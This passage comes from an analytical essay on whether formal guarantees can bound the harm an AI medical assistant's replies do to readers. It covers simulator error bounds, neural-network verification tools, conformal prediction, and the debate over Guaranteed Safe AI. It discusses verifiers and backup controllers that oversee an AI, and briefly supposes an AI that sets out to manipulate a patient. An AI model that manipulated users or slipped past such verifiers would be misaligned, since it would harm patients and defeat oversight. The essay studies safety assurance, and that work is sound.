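K(H) − K̂(H) = Σ_{y in H} [K(y) − K̂(y)] ≤ Σ_{y: K(y) > K̂(y)} [K(y) − K̂(y)] = TVD(K, K̂).

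The middle step drops every negative term and adds any missing positive ones, so the sum cannot decrease. If the distance is at most η, the real probability of harm is at most K̂(H) + η. If K̂(H) is 0.000001 and η is 0.01, the bound is 0.010001.

This bound is just over the 1 percent limit in the medicine example, although the simulated risk is only one ten-thousandth of that limit. A better proof would hardly help, since even a simulated risk of zero gives a bound of 0.01. No argument based only on the simulated risk and the simulator's error can give a smaller bound, because the error might consist entirely of harmful reactions that the simulator counts as harmless.

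Measured distances are larger than this. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average TVD of 0.0607 on opinion surveys, which would give a bound of about 6 percent. That figure is also an average over questions and groups, but η has to hold for every reader and every text the verifier might approve.

TVD counts errors that don't matter here, such as confusing a call to the pharmacist with a call to the doctor, so a developer could instead bound only the error on H. But by the rule of three, showing that the simulator understates harm by less than one in a million takes data on about three million readers. Data on that many readers of one text would establish the limit without a simulator.

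A bound on the ratio of real to simulated probability would preserve small probabilities better. If the real probability is never more than 100 times the simulated one, a simulated risk of one in a million means a real risk of at most one in 10,000. But simulators tend to understate extremes, and even 20 percent too little spread makes a one-in-a-million reaction look about 700 times rarer than it is.

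### Errors over many steps

To extend the bound to n steps, imagine pairing the real Ben with the simulated one. If the two distributions are within η of each other at every step, the pairing can make both do the same thing with probability at least 1 − η, provided they have matched so far. They then match through all n steps with probability at least (1 − η)ⁿ. While they match, the real Ben comes to harm only if the simulated one does, so

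real risk ≤ simulated risk + 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ.

This is the source of Dalrymple and colleagues' (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance that the model is wrong at each step. The table shows how much the simulator's error adds to the risk.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.00001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

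With ε at 0.001 and n at 1,000, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.37. If each step is one morning's tablet, a simulator that is wrong one morning in a thousand supports almost no guarantee over two years and nine months. To keep the added risk to 1 percent over that period, the error per step must be about one in 100,000.

The formula also requires ε to be the chance of an error given that there has been none so far. An error rate measured separately at each step is not enough. Suppose the simulator is wrong about a different one of 1,000 readers on each of 1,000 mornings. The error rate is one in 1,000 every morning, yet by the end the simulator has been wrong about every reader. Without the stronger condition, the probability of no error is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε, which is zero here. The simulator can also be wrong about the same reader every morning. The error rate is still one in 1,000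 and the other 999 readers are safe, but that reader, who may be Ben, has no protection.

A verifier in a live conversation can restart its calculation from Ben's real messages, but the allowances for each step still add up. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, suggests a way around long horizons in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a *black-box simplex* architecture, the verifier checks, a couple of steps ahead, that a simple backup controller could still bring the system back to safety. If that check fails, it hands control to the backup, so it doesn't have to prove that the advanced AI stays safe indefinitely. For a medical assistant, the backup might be a set of replies approved by a pharmacist. This works only while Ben is still reading, because no reply can reach him after he has thrown the tablets away and closed the app.

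### What it takes to verify a neural network

The claim about the simulator is easy to prove when it concerns one profile and one text, and the simulator answers with one word from a short list. The verifier runs the simulator once and reads off the probability that a simulated user with that profile stops after that text. Proof becomes hard when the claim covers many inputs, such as every profile of a user who needs the tablet.

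Tools for proving such claims use *bound propagation*. They start with a range for each input and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain everything the network could produce. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, a and b, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes a − b and replaces any negative result with 0, and another does the same with b − a. The output is their sum. Each unit can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, so the simplest method concludes that the output lies between 0 and 2, and it can't prove that the output stays below 1.5.

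In fact the output never exceeds 1, because the two units are never positive together. The tool can prove this by splitting the problem into cases, a method called *branch and bound*. When a is at least b, the second unit is 0 and the output is at most 1. The other case is symmetrical, so the property holds. Each unit can double the number of cases, so the computation can grow very quickly with network size, and large networks have millions of units. Better tools use linear formulas instead of plain ranges, which tightens the bounds and reduces the splitting.

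Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the state of the field in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each problem in the competition has a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. Typical properties to verify are that small changes to an image don't change its label, that a collision-avoidance network gives permitted advice, or that a predictor of an aircraft part's remaining life stays within a plausible range.

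The networks in the competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though a network's inclusion doesn't mean that any tool proved something about it. The largest was an image classifier. Language models are transformers, which are harder to verify. The small image-recognition transformers in the competition had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and their designers deliberately kept them to two or three layers. Centaur has 70 billion parameters, more than 900,000 times as many. The benchmark closest to reading was a sentence classifier with about 4,000 parameters that took 30 numbers as input.

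Even a much faster tool would need a description of the inputs. For an image, "every picture within a small distance of this one" is a well-defined range, but "every user who needs the tablet" has no such definition. There are 10²⁵⁰ possible profiles of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Most are nonsense, and nobody has a formal rule that picks out the ones that describe a person.

Some of these obstacles underlie the complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what the tools can usefully verify. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used program for testing software. He adds that a proof is irrelevant to the real program if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers. At least one competition tool, PyRAT, accounts for rounding, so that problem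 has a solution for small networks.

### Bounds for a single prompt

Since his talk, researchers have proved results about much larger language models by fixing the prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) treats the possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds a token, with the probability the model assigns to it. The program always extends the most probable unfinished response, and it uses a fixed checking program to classify each finished one as acceptable or unacceptable. If acceptable responses account for 90 percent of the probability at some point in the search, unacceptable ones for 0.4 percent, and unfinished ones for the rest, the true chance of an acceptable response must be between 90 and 99.6 percent. Further search narrows the range.

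They applied this method to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, testing for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, the method certified up to 7.6 times more prompts as risky than a verifier based on random samples. Certifying that a prompt is safe is harder when the limit is strict. The verifier can show that the risk is at most 1 percent only if the unfinished and unacceptable responses together account for no more than 1 percent of the probability. Meeting that condition may be practical for a simulated Ben who answers in a sentence, but much less so for one who writes his side of a week-long conversation.

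Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search a similar tree for harmful responses only. The probabilities of those they find add up to a guaranteed minimum for the probability of harm, so the method can prove a model unsafe but never safe. They also describe sampling as an alternative. If n runs produce no harmful response, an exact statistical interval puts the probability of one below 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With α at 1 percent, 5.3 million harmless runs bound the risk at one in a million. Simulated readers count as evidence here because the claim is about the simulator, but each run still covers only one profile and one text.

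So Hatfield-Dodds is right about size when the claim covers every reader, but too pessimistic when it covers a single prompt. A verifier that checks one answer for one user at a time needs only the single-prompt claim, and the main obstacle there is how much the simulated Ben differs from the real one.

### Why interpretability is not yet an audit

An auditor who understood how the simulator worked could assess that distance without measuring it on every text. Interpretability research tries to provide that understanding by finding what the numbers inside a network represent. Nazeri and colleagues use one of its results to speed up the search. They average the model's internal state over harmful responses and subtract its average over harmless ones. Shifting that state in the resulting direction makes harmful responses more likely.

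The method is designed so that its guarantee doesn't depend on this direction being right. If the direction were meaningless, the search would find fewer harmful responses and the bound would be weaker, but still valid. This is a sensible use of a finding that comes with no guarantee, but an audit would need more. A researcher might find a direction in a simulator that corresponds to distrust of doctors, and use it to look for profiles of simulated readers who stop taking their tablets. An auditor would also have to show that nothing else in the network can make a simulated reader stop, and that distrust works the same way in people. Inspecting the network can't establish the second point.

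Dalrymple and colleagues discuss extracting readable rules from a network and proving things about those rules. They warn that a skilled player's rules may be more complicated than the rules of the game, as in chess, where the game is far easier to write down than a winning strategy. For a reader model, the learned strategy itself has to be described. There is no simpler set of rules to describe instead, unless a search finds a short formula, as one did for how people judge products from expert ratings.

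### The simulator as it stands

The least demanding way to use a simulator is to treat it as a black box and calculate with it, which takes little compute. The calculation proves a bound on the simulated risk for a stated profile and text. Applying that bound to people requires assuming a value of η, for which the calculation provides no support. A simulator that returns one distribution also fails as a sound model, as the 0.5 percent average did for Ben.

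### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* makes any simulator return a list of possible reactions, with a guaranteed chance that the list contains the real one. Suppose the developer gives the tablet answer to 999 randomly chosen users and records how each one reacts. Each user's score is one minus the probability the simulator gave to their real reaction, so reactions the simulator rated unlikely score high. The developer uses the 990th-lowest score as a cutoff. For the next user, the verifier lists every reaction that would score no higher than the cutoff.

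If the new user comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls among the ten highest at most 1 percent of the time. The list therefore contains their real reaction at least 99 percent of the time. This guarantee holds for any simulator and doesn't require a value of η, but a bad simulator produces long lists.

Suppose the verifier approves an answer only when "stopped" is not on the list. The chance that a user receives an approved answer and then stops is at most 1 percent. But the chance that a user who receives an approved answer will stop can be higher. If the verifier approves one answer in five, all of the failures might be among the approved answers, and up to 5 percent of the users who receive them could stop.

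The guarantee also holds only on average over readers. If 0.5 percent of them stop, a list that always leaves out "stopped" passes the test, and Ben gets the answer. The developer could calibrate separately on 999 people like Ben, if it knew how to recognize them. A guarantee of one in a million would take 999,999 users.

The method assumes that future cases resemble past ones, so that the new user could have been any of the thousand. This assumption fails if readers change over time or if the assistant searches for answers the verifier will approve.

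Conformal prediction can also support the claim about the network itself, though neither use replaces the other. Kaulen and colleagues report that one team in the competition uses it to bound a network's outputs because it scales better to large networks and inputs, although the resulting guarantees are only probabilistic.

### An envelope around the simulator

A developer can instead build the simulator's possible error into the world model. In place of one distribution, the model returns every distribution within a certain distance of the simulator's:

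E(s, x) = { P : TVD(P, K̂(· | s, x)) ≤ η(s, x) }.

The verifier must show that the limit holds for every reader in the envelope, and the worst of these has a risk of K̂(H) + η(s, x), capped at 1. The arithmetic is the same as before, but η is now stated in the world model, where it can vary between readers and texts and an auditor can dispute it. The model is sound if every real reader is inside the envelope.

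Suppose the developer has tested plain answers about common medicines and can defend an η of 0.005 for them. With a simulated risk of 0.3 percent, the bound is 0.8 percent and the answer passes. For a new kind of answer, the developer can defend only an η of 0.06, so the bound is at least 6 percent, above the 1 percent limit, even if no simulated reader stops. The assistant could then give only answers similar to those already tested, for which it least needs a simulator.

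Dalrymple and colleagues propose a form of nondeterminism that can be less wasteful. Their model would give each person a set of possible behaviors, each of which may involve chance, and the verifier would check the specification against every one. Suppose some users stop taking the tablet if an answer admits that it causes tiredness, and others stop if the answer avoids the question, because they feel deceived. If the model allows either behavior at every moment, the verifier has to block both answers. If each user instead keeps one behavior, the assistant could first ask a question to find out which it is, then choose its answer. The verifier could approve that strategy, provided the user's reply reliably reveals their behavior.

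They turn to nondeterminism because they expect a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in models of people. They argue that a model with both would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. This is plausible for a model of everything a person might do, but less convincing for a single outcome under narrow conditions. For product choices, the two-parameter formula was both interpretable and about as accurate as Centaur. The trade-off is real for open text, where nobody has found a comparable formula.

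### Weighing many models

A fourth approach keeps many theories of the reader and gives each a probability based on the data. Dalrymple and colleagues describe it, citing their co-author Yoshua Bengio. Calculating exactly over all theories is not feasible, so a neural network learns to draw theories in proportion to their probability. More computing brings the draws closer to the correct proportions. The theories could be readable cause-and-effect models.

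Whether the verifier approves an answer depends on how it combines the theories' predictions. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 percent and predicts that 0.5 percent of users like Ben will stop. A second has a probability of 9 percent and predicts 2 percent, and a third has a probability of 1 percent and predicts 30 percent. The weighted average is 0.93 percent, so a verifier that uses the average approves the answer. A more cautious verifier blocks it because the third theory, which has not been ruled out, predicts a disaster.

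If one of the theories is true, the chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting weight is at most δ, however much data arrives. Suppose the true theory started with a weight of one in 1,000. With at least 99 percent probability, its weight never falls below one in 100,000. A cautious verifier, which enforces the limit under every theory with at least that weight, therefore enforces it under the true one with at least 99 percent confidence, and needs no separate figure for the simulator's error.

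The drawback is that untested theories survive. For example, a theory that people like Ben stop if the answer contains a joke keeps its weight until somebody gives such people an answer with a joke, and the verifier will block jokes until then. As more theories enter the collection, the verifier will block more kinds of text.

The argument fails if the true theory is not in the collection. If a language model proposes the theories, they may all leave out the same thing, such as the effect on Ben of hearing for the first time that he was right about the tiredness. The least wrong theory would then get the most weight, possibly nearly all of it. Approximate calculation adds a further gap, because a guarantee that the weights would be right with unlimited computing does not limit how wrong they are today.

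### The dispute over guarantees about people

Ammann's article replies to two main critics, Hatfield-Dodds and Andrew Dickson. Dickson argues that any proof will be about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world rather than the world itself, and that useful proofs would need detailed measurements of the world's starting state. He says we should not expect, for example, chatbots with proofs that they will never misinform.

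Ammann accepts that the guarantees concern a model but argues that this need not matter if the model is sound. On this view, soundness matters more than precision. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still be correct. Nor does a model need complete data about the starting state, because it can allow for every state that might be the real one.

In principle, this answers Dickson's point about measurement. For readers, though, the missing measurements still make a verifier less useful, because if it can't tell Ana from Ben, it has to withhold the answer from both.

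Her best example of a useful sound model comes from biology. She argues that a model can guarantee that a virus won't infect people by checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells and rejecting any virus that might get in. It doesn't need to predict the course of an illness, though it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. The method works because infection has to begin with entry into a cell, and known molecules control that entry. Nobody has found a comparable step between reading a sentence and deciding to stop a medicine.

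Sometimes a developer can create one outside the reader's mind. If a nurse gave Ben his medicine as a monthly injection, no text could make him miss a dose before the next appointment. A proof could rely on that without any model of what he believes. But his safety would come from the injection, and an assistant that can only write has no such control.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, since someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather ask directly what could go wrong and why. He seems to be right about black-box simulators, because η is just the original question in a new form. A simulator can still reduce the work if one validated model covers many answers. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this benefit when developers reuse a world model for new AI systems. It is available for a fixed list of replies but not for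 free conversation, where each new answer raises the question of η again.

Their paper also replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if accurate models are. For readers, this argument applies at most to an AI that sets out to manipulate Ben. The plain answer about tiredness could harm him without anyone having predicted it. Even a manipulative AI only needs to rank messages by their likely effect on him, whereas a verifier needs to know how large the risk is.

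Ammann also points out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage for readable models, because a psychologist can reject their rules one by one. The assumption that no reader differs from a learned simulator by more than 0.01 is just as explicit, but it has no parts to inspect, and Ammann wants people to be able to audit the models.

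The two sides are closer on chatbots than the titles of their articles suggest. Ammann writes that she doesn't consider the approach promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She also considers it less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers lets a model treat them as a group. An electricity company can forecast a city's demand because the habits of a million households average out. The same averaging would help a verifier check a specification about total sales of a medicine, as long as the customers acted independently, but it can't help a verifier decide whether to send an answer to Ben.
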